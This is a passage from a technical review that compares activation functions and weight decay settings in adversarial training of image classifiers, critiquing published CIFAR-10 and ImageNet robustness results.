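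In the trained networks, PSSiLU's β ended at 0, which makes it the same function as PSiLU. Yet the PSSiLU networks were more robust than the PSiLU networks by 3.0 points on ResNet-18 and 1.6 on WRN-28-10. Dai and colleagues conclude that the extra parameter helps training find a better minimum, but I don't think the evidence is strong enough to support that.

The penalty on β was tuned on the same architecture. PSiLU matched or beat PSSiLU on VGG-16, under TRADES, and with TinyImages. Chance differences between single runs would explain the results at least as well. A ResNet-18 with β fixed at 0.3 reached 56.8%, also above PSiLU, although the workshop sweeps had found that positive outputs for negative inputs were harmful.

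### Training without extra images

The preprint and the workshop version disagree most about training on CIFAR-10 alone. All figures are AutoAttack accuracies.

| Function | ResNet-18, preprint | ResNet-18, workshop | WRN-28-10, preprint | WRN-28-10, workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.58% | 48.46% | 45.98% | 51.95% |
| SiLU | 46.78% | 47.41% | 47.51% | 48.39% |
| PSiLU | 45.45% | 49.64% | 47.03% | 51.92% |
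| PSoftplus | 44.48% | 49.28% | 46.68% | 52.74% |
| PSSiLU | 44.70% | 49.27% | 48.26% | 51.47% |

Fixed SiLU beats ReLU on both networks in the preprint but loses on both in the workshop version, by 1.1 and 3.6 points. Between the two versions, ReLU's results rose by 3.9 points on ResNet-18 and 6.0 on WRN-28-10. The 6.0-point rise is more than twice PSSiLU's gain over ReLU on WRN-28-10 with generated images. The change may come from the learning rate schedule, which fell gradually along a cosine curve in the preprint but dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 in the workshop sweeps.

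Against the stronger baselines, the trainable smooth functions gain between 0.8 and 1.2 points on ResNet-18 and between −0.5 and 0.8 on WRN-28-10. The workshop paper still reports that PSSiLU beats ReLU by 2.28 points on WRN-28-10 without extra data, but that margin comes from the preprint. In the workshop paper's own table, PSSiLU is 0.48 points behind ReLU. The ReLU results with generated images are the same in both versions, so the baseline for the headline result was not strengthened in the same way, if that was possible.

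The preprint covers two other datasets without extra images. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-28-10 reached 24.8% with PSoftplus and 23.5% with ReLU. On ImageNette, fixed SiLU was the most robust function at 64.1%, ahead of PSoftplus (62.8%), PSiLU (62.4%), PSSiLU (61.2%) and ReLU (60.5%).

### The shapes that training chose

The workshop version lists the values of α that networks learned on CIFAR-10 without extra images. Readers can compare these values with the best ones from the sweeps.

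| Function | Learned α, ResNet-18 | Learned α, WRN-28-10 | Best fixed α, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReLU | −0.41 | −0.46 | 0 |
| PELU | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0 |
| PSiLU | 9.38 | 10.90 | about 5 |
| PSoftplus | 27.34 | 39.77 | above 1 |
| PReLU+ | −3.24 | 5.93 | little effect |
| ReBLU | 4.10 | 3.55 | above 0 |

The learned shapes of PSiLU and PSoftplus both moved closer to ReLU. At α = 9.38, PSiLU differs from ReLU by at most 0.03. The learned curvatures are about 5 for PSiLU and 7 to 10 for PSoftplus, which is about ten times the curvature of SiLU or more. These values are within the range of 4 to 10 where Yu and colleagues later found that robustness peaks.

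PReLU began as ReLU, the best shape in its family, but training moved it away. PELU's α began at 1 and fell past 0, where PELU has the same shape as ReLU, to a negative value. Dai and colleagues suspect that an optimisation difficulty keeps these functions from reaching α = 0. A simpler explanation is that the optimiser adjusts α to lower the loss on the training images, and positive outputs for negative inputs seem to help with that while harming test accuracy. LiSHT, which also gives positive outputs for negative inputs, had the highest robust training accuracy and the lowest robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 among the five standard functions that Singla and colleagues compared. PReLU's learned slope of −0.41 corresponds to β = 0.29 in PSSiLU, which would explain why PSSiLU needs such a heavy penalty on β.

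Learning α also brought no clear benefit over a well-chosen fixed value. On ResNet-18, the best fixed settings of PSiLU and PSoftplus exceeded 49%, and the learned versions reached 49.64% and 49.28%. A trainable parameter removes the need for a sweep, but the robustness seems to come from the shape, a ReLU with a slightly rounded corner. Without extra data, this shape improves robustness by about a point. This work includes no test of a fixed PSiLU with α near 10 on generated images, which would show whether the larger gains there also come from shape alone.

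*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that PSiLU and PSSiLU were more robust than ReLU on ImageNet but less robust than fixed SiLU, the same order as on ImageNette.

### Other learned activations

Trainable activations for robustness predate PSSiLU. *SPLASH* (2020) introduced learned piecewise-linear functions, which are continuous but have several kinks. Dai and colleagues group it with work that did not use adversarial training.

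*SPARTA* (Guo, Juefei-Xu et al., 2021) multiplies ReLU's output by a weight between 0 and 1, which a small sub-network computes for each position from the layer's whole input. The resulting function still has a kink at zero. In ResNet-18s trained with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, replacing ReLU with SPARTA raised robust accuracy from 68.5% to 70.7% under PGD-10 and from 24.4% to 27.5% under PGD-50. The drop of 43 to 44 points between ten and fifty steps is far larger than usual and suggests that the ten-step attack stopped well short of the worst perturbation. Guo and colleagues attribute part of the gain to weights below 1, which shrink the gradients that an attack follows, so these results need confirming with a gradient-free attack.

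*dynActivation* (2026) gives each layer two trainable numbers and mixes a standard function with a straight line:

$$f(x) = (\alpha-\beta)\,\text{BaseAct}(x) + \beta x$$

With ReLU as the base, this function has slope β for negative inputs and slope α for positive ones, so it keeps the kink unless the slopes are equal. With SiLU or GELU as the base, it is smooth, and its curvature is |α − β| times that of the base function. Training can therefore flatten or sharpen the bend separately in each layer, which the shared parameters of Dai and colleagues do not allow.

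## A 2026 search for the best curvature

Dai and colleagues let training set an activation function's curvature, or how sharply it bends. Yu and colleagues fixed the curvature in advance and trained a separate network for each setting. In March 2026 they reported that robust accuracy rises with curvature, peaks at a curvature between 4 and 10, and then falls. SiLU, GELU, Mish and ELU all have curvatures of 1 or less, and ReLU's is unbounded, so by their results none of these standard functions is in the best range. Yu and colleagues call the role of curvature unexplored, but Singla and colleagues and Dai and colleagues had both varied it five years earlier, in work that Yu and colleagues do not cite.

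### The 2025 forerunner

The family grew out of an earlier proposal. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, introduced the activation function

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{-\alpha x}) + x,\qquad x \text{ clipped to } [-\gamma/\alpha,\ \gamma/\alpha]$$

Since $x = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log e^{\alpha x}$, the two terms combine into $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x})$, which is softplus. Only the clipping is new.

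They justified the clipping with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee on the gap between training and test performance. Clipping caps each unit's output at about γ/α, so with γ fixed, their complexity bound falls as α grows. They set γ to about 66.7 in every experiment.

They then trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with PGD and weight averaging. RCR-AF did best at α = 36, with 51.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 49.82% for ReLU, 49.36% for GELU and 47.45% for SiLU. Each baseline figure is the best of three runs. The RCR-AF figure comes from a single run, but that run was the best in a sweep of α from 5 to 50.

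At α = 36 the curvature is 9, inside the range that the 2026 paper later recommended. The cap is at 1.85, where the slope drops abruptly from almost 1 to 0. RCR-AF therefore has a kink about as large as ReLU's and is not smooth in the sense that Xie and colleagues used. If the inputs followed a standard normal distribution, about 3% would lie beyond the kink.

A sharp softplus worked well in ordinary training, where clean accuracy peaked at 96.50% with α = 43, half a point above ReLU. But accuracy declined noticeably once α passed 50, whereas the complexity argument that had motivated a sharp softplus predicts that generalisation keeps improving as α grows. The 2025 explanation was that a large α restricts what the network can represent. According to the 2026 paper, it is a small α that does this, while a large α does harm by sharpening the loss. The paper's formulas also leave out the clipping.

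### Building the family from softplus

The 2026 family has three members. Each comes from the one before by taking the derivative and multiplying by x:

$$f_0(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x})$$

$$f_1(x) = x f_0'(x) = x\,s(\alpha x)$$

$$f_2(x) = x f_1'(x) = x\,s(\alpha x) + \alpha x^2\, s(\alpha x)\big(1-s(\alpha x)\big)$$

So f₀ is softplus and f₁ is the family that contains SiLU, with α in the place of Singla and colleagues' β.

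Each round doubles the second derivative at zero, because the second derivative of $x f'$ is $2f'' + x f'''$ and the last term vanishes at x = 0. Softplus has a second derivative of α/4 at zero, so f₁ has α/2 and f₂ has α. All three functions bend most sharply at zero, so these values are their curvatures. A curvature of 7 requires α = 28 for f₀, 14 for f₁ and 7 for f₂.

At those settings the functions are very close to ReLU. The function $x\,s(14x)$ differs from ReLU by at most 0.02. For softplus with α = 28 the largest difference is 0.025, and for f₂ with α = 7 it is just under 0.04. The 2025 paper had described softplus with α = 20 as nearly indistinguishable from ReLU on a plot.

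### The sweep

Yu and colleagues trained 150 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each of the three functions at every whole-number α from 1 to 50. They ran each setting once because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. They tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255.

The three curves of robust accuracy differ widely when plotted against α but nearly coincide when plotted against curvature, up to a curvature of about 15. Accuracy peaks at a curvature between 4 and 10 and then falls, fastest for f₂. The evidence for this fall is weakest for softplus, whose curvature reaches only 12.5 at α = 50.

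Yu and colleagues concluded from the overlap that robustness depends mainly on maximum curvature, not on the function's form. The overlap does show that curvature is a better common scale than α, but it can't identify curvature as the cause because other properties change with it. Each function's slope rises from 0 to 1 overall, so a higher peak in the second derivative means a narrower bend. Doubling α doubles the curvature and halves both the width of the bend and the largest gap from ReLU. At equal curvature, the three functions' gaps are within a factor of two of each other. A rule based on keeping the function within a few hundredths of ReLU would fit the same curves about as well.

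The main sweep used DAJAT, a training method that Addepalli, Jain and Babu designed to make strong data augmentation work in adversarial training (*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, 2022). It trains on a lightly altered version of each image and on heavily altered ones, with separate batch normalisation for the two kinds. The attack takes only two steps, each as large as the perturbation limit, and the limit grows during training. Before each update, the method moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, so that training favours weights for which nearby weights also give a low loss.

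With two such large steps, the attack still depends on how close to linear the loss is, so part of any gain from a rounded corner could come from better attack gradients, as in single-step training. Better gradients are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The peak stayed between 4 and 10 when Yu and colleagues switched to TRADES or to DKL, which uses a modified version of the same kind of loss, and also on CIFAR-100 and WRN-28-10. They ran these checks only with f₁.

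### Tuned functions against fixed ones

For the final comparison, Yu and colleagues set all three functions to a curvature of 7 and compared them with standard activations, again using DAJAT and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The values in the column for the largest gap from ReLU follow from the formulas.

| Function | Curvature | Largest gap from ReLU | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
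| ReLU | unbounded | 0 | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | unbounded | 0.01 per unit of negative input | 84.52% | 51.24% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 0.17 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 0.31 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 0.28 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1 | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| f₀ (softplus), α = 28 | 7 | 0.025 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| f₁, α = 14 | 7 | 0.02 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| f₂, α = 7 | 7 | 0.04 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

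The three tuned functions beat ReLU by 3.1 to 3.4 points in robust accuracy and also have higher clean accuracy. GELU, the best of the standard functions, is only 0.3 points above ReLU.

Yu and colleagues give Mish a curvature of 0.362, which is too low, since its second derivative at zero is 0.64. With this correction, GELU, Mish and SiLU rank in the same order by curvature as by robustness, which supports their case. ELU still doesn't fit. It has the highest curvature of the four smooth standard functions but is 5 points less robust than SiLU, which has half the curvature. The gap from ReLU explains ELU's result better, because ELU levels off at −1 for very negative inputs and so departs furthest from ReLU. Ranking the functions by this gap puts only Mish and SiLU in the wrong order, and their robustness differs by 0.7 points.

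The comparison also favours the tuned family because the baselines were not tuned. SiLU is f₁ with α = 1, so its row repeats the first setting of the sweep, and GELU is close to f₁ with α = 1.7. The table therefore compares the middle of the sweep with its low end. Rescaling the weights turns SiLU into $x\,s(14x)$, so the 6.7-point difference between them comes from how training proceeds, and tuning weight decay for SiLU might recover part of it.

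Yu and colleagues describe no held-out images for choosing the curvature of 7, so they seem to have chosen it from results on the test set. Picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate its accuracy. If runs at one setting varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 50 equally good settings would come out about 0.7 points above the average, far less than the 3-point gain. The three functions, each trained separately at a curvature of 7, also finished within 0.3 points of each other, which would be unlikely if the choice had rested on one lucky run. Selection may have inflated the gain somewhat, but the untuned baselines are the bigger concern.

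f₀ and f₁ require modestly more computation than ReLU. In ordinary training of a ResNet-18 for 20 epochs, ReLU took 5.88 minutes and 0.73 GB of memory, f₀ took 6.30 minutes and 0.99 GB, f₁ took 6.93 minutes and 1.25 GB, and f₂ took 8.86 minutes and 2.30 GB. Yu and colleagues recommend f₀ or f₁ because f₂ is no more robust.

### The argument from the loss surface

They explain the peak in terms of how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change, whereas Singla and colleagues had considered how the network's output curves as the image changes. The derivation uses a network with one hidden layer and the squared loss, $L = \frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$. Unit $i$ receives the sum $z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i$, and the output is $f = \sum_i v_i\,\sigma(z_i) + c$.

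A small change in the weight $w_{ij}$ changes $z_i$ by $x_j$ times as much, which changes the output in proportion to the slope $\sigma'(z_i)$ and the outgoing weight $v_i$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = (f-y)\,v_i\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x_j$$

Both f and $\sigma'(z_i)$ depend on $w_{ij}$, so differentiating again gives two terms:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_{ij}^2} = \big(v_i\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x_j\big)^2 + (f-y)\,v_i\,\sigma''(z_i)\,x_j^2$$

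The squared term contains only the activation's slope, while the other contains its second derivative multiplied by the prediction error f − y. In deeper networks, the same calculation adds up second derivatives from every later layer, weighted by squared slopes and squared weights along each path. A sharper activation can therefore increase the curvature of the loss with respect to individual weights, and Yu and colleagues cite work linking such sharp minima to worse generalisation.

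To test this, they calculated the second derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and took the root mean square, because positive and negative values would cancel in a plain sum. As activation curvature increases, this value falls and then rises, with its minimum at a curvature between 4 and 10, where robustness peaks.

The match is suggestive, but the derivation explains at most the right half of the U. Lower curvature shrinks the σ″ term, so by this formula the loss should keep getting flatter as curvature falls below 4, but it gets sharper. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low curvature to networks that are nearly linear, and they show that clean accuracy drops there too, but they don't derive why the loss sharpens. SiLU, GELU, Mish and ELU all have curvatures below 4, in the range the derivation doesn't explain.

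Even on the right side, the peak of σ″ predicts its average poorly. Training minimises the loss averaged over many images, and a sharp activation has a large second derivative for only a few of them. With inputs from a standard normal distribution, the average of σ″ is 0.35 for SiLU and 0.40 for $x\,s(14x)$, although the peak is 14 times higher for $x\,s(14x)$. The few large contributions could make the measured value larger, especially on small batches, but not in proportion to the curvature.

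Yu and colleagues measured sharpness on networks they trained on unaltered images, but robustness on adversarially trained ones. They argue that the σ″ term matters in adversarial training because prediction errors stay large. By the same reasoning, it should matter least in the networks whose sharpness they measured, because a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered images usually ends up fitting nearly every CIFAR-10 training image. A direct test would measure the adversarial loss of the networks in the main sweep.

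DAJAT's weight perturbations already favour flat minima. If flatness were the reason for the peak, high curvature should therefore do less harm with DAJAT than in plain adversarial training.

The result depends little on the use of squared loss. For a two-class network trained with cross-entropy, the same steps give the same two terms, except that the squared term is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and the prediction error is p − y.

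### The ranking on other data

Other comparisons on CIFAR-10 mostly agree with a preference for sharp bends. On ImageNet the preference reverses.

| Work | Dataset and network | Most robust curvature | Gain over ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4 to 10 | 3.1 to 3.4 points |
| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 9 | 2.1 points |
| Singla and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5, the highest in the sweep | 0.3 points at the best checkpoint |
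| Dai and colleagues, fixed-α sweep in the 2022 workshop version | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, no extra images | about 2.5 for $x\,s(\alpha x)$ | about 1 point |
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 (SiLU) | 9.3 points |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, PGD-3 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 (SiLU) | 1.8 points |

Singla and colleagues found the same rise and fall with plain PGD-10 training. In their sweep, final robust accuracy rose from 45.24% at a curvature of 0.25 to 50.63% at 5, and they report that it starts to fall at much larger values. Their gain over ReLU was about a tenth of the gain in the 2026 paper, so CIFAR-10 studies agree much more closely on the shape of the curve than on the size of the gain.

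The CIFAR-10 check by Xie and colleagues also fits. Softplus did best, followed by GELU and then ReLU, with SiLU and ELU behind them. Six years later, Yu and colleagues found the same order with a different training method. Dang and colleagues tested ten alternatives, each with a fixed shape, and chose ReLU for the rest of their CIFAR-10 experiments.

In the single-step ImageNet experiments of Xie and colleagues, robust accuracy fell as curvature rose towards the supposed best range. SiLU (curvature 0.5) reached 42.3%, followed by ELU (curvature 1) and then softplus with α = 10 (curvature 2.5) at 38.7%. Single-step training might favour low curvature because it relies on one gradient being accurate over a long step. But SiLU also beat GELU by 0.8 points when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with three-step PGD, and Peng and colleagues found fixed SiLU more robust on ImageNet than versions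 with learned sharpness.

The reversal may have occurred because the effect of an activation function's curvature depends on the size of its inputs. Weight decay affects that size, and Xie and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 on ImageNet, a fifth of what Singla and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. With weaker decay, SiLU's inputs may grow large enough that it no longer needs a sharper bend. The range of 4 to 10 would then apply to CIFAR networks under their usual settings, not to adversarial training in general. Yu and colleagues followed the original implementation of each training method, so their sweeps do not show whether the best curvature depends on weight decay.

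## CIFAR-10 comparisons with tuned training recipes

Changing only the weight decay can lower a ReLU network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than Yu and colleagues gained by replacing ReLU with their best function. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) showed this effect. Of the 21 published methods whose settings it listed, four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs.

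### How far weight decay moves robust accuracy

Pang and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with ReLU, PGD-10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Every run lasted 110 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 105. They kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy and varied only the weight decay and network width.

| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack |
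|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% | 47.58% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% | 49.03% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 53.26% |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy moved by less than 0.3 points, so anyone tuning weight decay on clean accuracy would have missed the effect. Doubling the network's width, which takes much more compute, added between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

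Networks with a small weight decay learned faster at first but overfit earlier. Keeping the best checkpoint should partly compensate for the earlier overfitting, but it did not close the gap. Pang and colleagues also tried cutting the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before the networks with weaker weight decay started to overfit. Clean accuracy then matched that of the network trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, but robust accuracy was still lower, so weight decay does more than delay overfitting.

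The effect is smaller with other training methods. Going from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points to the WRN-34-10 above, between 2.3 and 2.9 points with TRADES, and 1.1 points with the single-step method of Wong and colleagues.

### Eight activation functions on a ResNet-18

Pang and colleagues then compared activation functions on a ResNet-18, using the shape parameters that Xie and colleagues recommended for ImageNet, with α = 10 for softplus. They did not include SiLU, and they tested only against PGD-10.

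| Function | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Difference from ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.0005 | 82.80% | 54.30% | +0.7 |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | 82.52% | 53.58% | |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.0005 | 82.11% | 53.25% | −0.3 |
| GELU | 0.0005 | 80.42% | 52.21% | −1.4 |
| ELU | 0.00005 | 82.17% | 52.08% | −1.5 |
| CELU | 0.00005 | 81.37% | 51.37% | −2.2 |
| SELU | 0.00005 | 78.88% | 49.53% | −4.1 |
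| Tanh | 0.00005 | 80.13% | 49.12% | −4.5 |

Four of the functions were trained with a tenth of ReLU's weight decay because they did much worse at 0.0005. The lower value helped, but it did not come from a full search, so ELU might have done better still at 0.0001 or 0.0002.

ELU and CELU are the same function when a = 1. If Pang and colleagues used that value for both, the 0.7-point gap between the two results is the difference between two runs of the same network, and it is as large as Softplus's lead over ReLU.

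From this table they concluded that CIFAR-10 models seem to do better with activation functions that never return negative values. Only ReLU and softplus fit that description, and they took the top two places. But softplus at α = 10 is also very close to ReLU. GELU and ELU differ from ReLU more, and the gap between tanh and ReLU grows without limit because tanh also levels off for positive inputs. Distance from ReLU predicts most of the ranking about as well as whether the function can return negative values. Leaky ReLU, which differs from ReLU only in returning small negative values, scored 0.3 points lower than ReLU, which could be chance.

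### Softplus on larger networks

Pang and colleagues ran further softplus comparisons using AutoAttack, all with a weight decay of 0.0005 for both activation functions and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training | Network | ReLU | Softplus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 49.06% | 50.51% | +1.45 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 53.80% | 53.88% | +0.08 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-20 | 54.39% | 54.21% | −0.18 |
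| PGD-10 | WRN-34-10 | 52.19% | 52.70% | +0.51 |
| PGD-10 | WRN-34-20 | 53.26% | 53.64% | +0.38 |

The gain is clear on ResNet-18 but almost absent on the Wide ResNets, the smaller of which has about four times as many weights. Pang and colleagues inferred that smoothness helps more when a network has too little capacity for adversarial training. Singla and colleagues similarly reported that SiLU's advantage disappeared in very wide networks.

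Pang and colleagues estimated how much results vary between runs by training a WRN-34-10 with TRADES and ReLU five times. The standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was 0.10 points at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 0.24 points at a slightly smaller limit. With the larger figure, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. All four Wide ResNet differences could therefore be due to chance. The ResNet-18 difference is far too large for that, if ResNet-18 runs vary about as much.

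Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less certain labels, such as 90% for the correct class. On WRN-34-10, it reduced softplus's PGD-10 lead over ReLU from half a point without smoothing to 0.27 points with a smoothing of 0.1. With 0.2, softplus trailed ReLU by 0.09 points.

The capacity explanation is plausible, but it is based on results from one small network. Xie and colleagues found a 2.3-point gain for softplus on the same architecture with single-step training, which is consistent with this explanation.

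### SiLU with and without extra images

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested six activation functions on a WRN-28-10 with PGD-10 at 8/255, using the same recipe for all six. Without extra images, the network trained for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that fell tenfold halfway through and again at three quarters. With extra images, it trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 images from TinyImages labelled by a separate classifier.

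Their protocol was more careful than most in this debate. They chose checkpoints on held-out images, and for each setting they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on those images. The ReLU figures, however, are averages over ten runs. This gives the alternatives a small advantage, because the better of two runs beats the average. Given the spread they measured, the advantage is at most about 0.14 points.

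The test combined the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack with a third that perturbs each image towards particular wrong classes. It left out AutoAttack's other two attacks, including the gradient-free one. On two published models, this combination gave robust accuracies within 0.06 points of full AutoAttack, so the figures are comparable.

| Function | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Difference | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images | Difference |
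|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84.85% | 50.80% | | 90.93% | 58.41% | |
| SiLU | 85.60% | 51.40% | +0.60 | 91.03% | 59.54% | +1.13 |
| GELU | 85.67% | 50.66% | −0.14 | 91.09% | 59.37% | +0.96 |
| Leaky ReLU | 85.21% | 51.00% | +0.20 | 90.77% | 58.55% | +0.14 |
| Softplus | 83.59% | 50.61% | −0.19 | 89.87% | 57.83% | −0.58 |
| ELU | 81.87% | 49.20% | −1.60 | 89.13% | 56.48% | −1.93 |

(The text of the paper puts SiLU's gain without extra images at 0.8 points. The table implies 0.6.)

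ReLU's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points across the ten runs without extra images and 0.25 with them. SiLU's lead is therefore probably real in both settings, and GELU's is probably real with extra images. Both leads are small compared with the 9.3 points that Xie and colleagues measured on ImageNet, but Gowal and colleagues noted that those runs had used weak training attacks. If smoothness helps mainly by providing a better gradient for a short attack, it should help less when the attack has ten steps.

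The other rows don't show that smoothness helps in general. With extra images, two smooth functions did better than ReLU and two did worse. Leaky ReLU, which is not smooth, did better than softplus and ELU in both settings. Gowal and colleagues concluded that smoother activations are not necessarily more robust and that ReLU "remains a good choice".

These results also count against the preference for non-negative outputs. SiLU, GELU and Leaky ReLU can all return negative values, and with extra images all three matched or beat ReLU, while softplus, whose outputs are never negative, did worse. The softplus result conflicts with the gains that Pang and colleagues found for it. Gowal and colleagues do not report the α they used. At α = 1, the default in common software, softplus curves much more gently than at α = 10.

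The two studies' results for capacity are easier to reconcile. With 500,000 added images, a network of the same size has less capacity relative to its data, and SiLU's gain roughly doubled. But the increase was half a point, and Dai and colleagues later found fixed SiLU less robust than ReLU on the same architecture with extra images from the same source.

### SiLU's share of the 65.88% model

Gowal and colleagues then combined their best choices in one recipe. A WRN-70-16 trained with extra images reached 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for the previous best model. In the abstract, they list SiLU as one of three ingredients, along with larger networks and weight averaging.

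Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it at test time. After each update, the average $\theta'$ becomes

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.995, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates.

The final model has no ReLU version, so its results alone cannot show how much SiLU contributed. The separate WRN-28-10 experiments allow an estimate. Each row below makes one change to the ReLU baseline.

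| Change to the baseline | Gain, CIFAR-10 only | Gain, extra images |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU in place of ReLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| TRADES in place of plain adversarial training | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging, τ = 0.995 | +1.30 | +0.73 |
| 70% of each batch from the extra images, up from 50% | | +0.95 |
| A newly selected set of 500,000 extra images | | +0.71 |
| WRN-34-20 in place of WRN-28-10 | +2.11 | +2.49 |

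With extra images, the individual gains from the five changes that don't affect network size add up to 4.6 points. The complete recipe on a WRN-28-10 beat the baseline by 4.4 points, so the gains are nearly additive, and SiLU accounts for about a quarter of them. Moving from WRN-28-10 (36 million weights) to WRN-70-16 (267 million) added another 3.1 points.

The headline model scores 7.5 points higher than the ReLU baseline. By this estimate, SiLU accounts for about 15% of that gain, weight averaging for about 10% and the larger network for about 40%. Without extra images, weight averaging produced twice the gain of SiLU.

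These shares are accurate only if SiLU helps a WRN-70-16 under the full recipe as much as it helped a WRN-28-10 under the plain one. Pang and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit might be smaller in a network that large.

### Two answers on weight decay

Gowal and colleagues also varied weight decay, though only with ReLU. On CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy hardly changed over a tenfold range, from 50.72% at 0.0001 to 50.80% at 0.0005 and 50.44% at 0.001. It fell to 45.74% with no weight decay and to 47.61% at 0.005. With extra images, robust accuracy was one point lower at 0.0001 than at 0.0005.

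Pang and colleagues had measured a loss of 5.8 points between the same two values on a slightly deeper network. The two teams' results agree fairly well at the better setting, where Gowal and colleagues got 51.18% from a WRN-34-10 and Pang and colleagues got 52.19%, but they differ on how much worse the weaker setting is.

Different learning rate schedules may explain the difference in results. Pang and colleagues kept the learning rate at its highest value for 100 of 110 epochs, so a network with little weight decay had a long time to overfit before the first cut. Their test with earlier cuts suggests that the schedule is not the full explanation. Whatever the cause, a weight decay that works poorly under one schedule can be harmless under another.

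Gowal and colleagues' comparison slightly favoured ReLU over SiLU. The shared value of 0.0005 was the best they tried for ReLU, but they did not search for SiLU's best. A separate search could only have raised SiLU's figure, apart from selection noise.

### A separate weight decay for each function

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues compared ReLU, SiLU, softplus and GELU on networks of many sizes, with several random seeds for each experiment. They objected that earlier claims in favor of smooth functions were based mostly on CIFAR-10, fairly small networks and one fixed set of training settings. They tuned weight decay for each function on CIFAR-10, then used those values to compare the functions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

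The baseline recipe resembles common practice, using TRADES with PGD-10 for 100 epochs, or PGD-7 on Tiny-ImageNet. The best weight decay differed between activation functions but was generally one of the higher values. When each function used its best weight decay, ReLU beat the smooth functions in most combinations of dataset and network size.

This is the most direct test of whether an unsuitable weight decay had been hurting smooth functions' results. It had, to some extent, but tuning the weight decay did not put them ahead. However, the search went no higher than 0.0005, so a function that did best at that value might do better with a larger one.

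Huang and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with what they call advanced adversarial training, modelled partly on the recipe of Gowal and colleagues. They still used TRADES, but trained for 400 epochs with weight averaging, batches of 512, and a training attack that starts with large steps. Under this recipe, the smooth functions, especially SiLU, gave what they describe as meaningful improvements over ReLU. They plot the results but don't state the size of the improvements in the text. They tested against FGSM, PGD-20, a 40-step attack with a different loss, and AutoAttack, but don't link their conclusions about activation functions to any particular attack. They kept ReLU in the network block they finally recommend.

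Several settings changed at once between the two recipes, so the experiment does not identify which one SiLU needs. Longer training is a good candidate, because SiLU had higher training error than ReLU in the CIFAR-10 runs of Xie and colleagues, and a network that fits the training data slowly has more to gain from four times as many epochs.

The effect of weight averaging is harder to interpret. Gowal and colleagues found that it keeps robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of checkpoint matters less. Huang and colleagues found that SiLU helped more in a recipe that already limits overfitting. If SiLU helped mainly by reducing robust overfitting, as Singla and colleagues argued, it should have helped less. Gowal and colleagues also measured a larger gain from SiLU with extra images, which reduce overfitting too. SiLU seems to help most when something else limits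 overfitting.

If that is right, the estimate of 1.1 points for SiLU in the 65.88% model may be too low, because it came from a recipe without weight averaging.

### Why the normalisation parameters matter

Huang and colleagues exempted the learned parameters of batch normalisation from weight decay because smooth functions did not work well otherwise. The position of these parameters in the network probably explains why.

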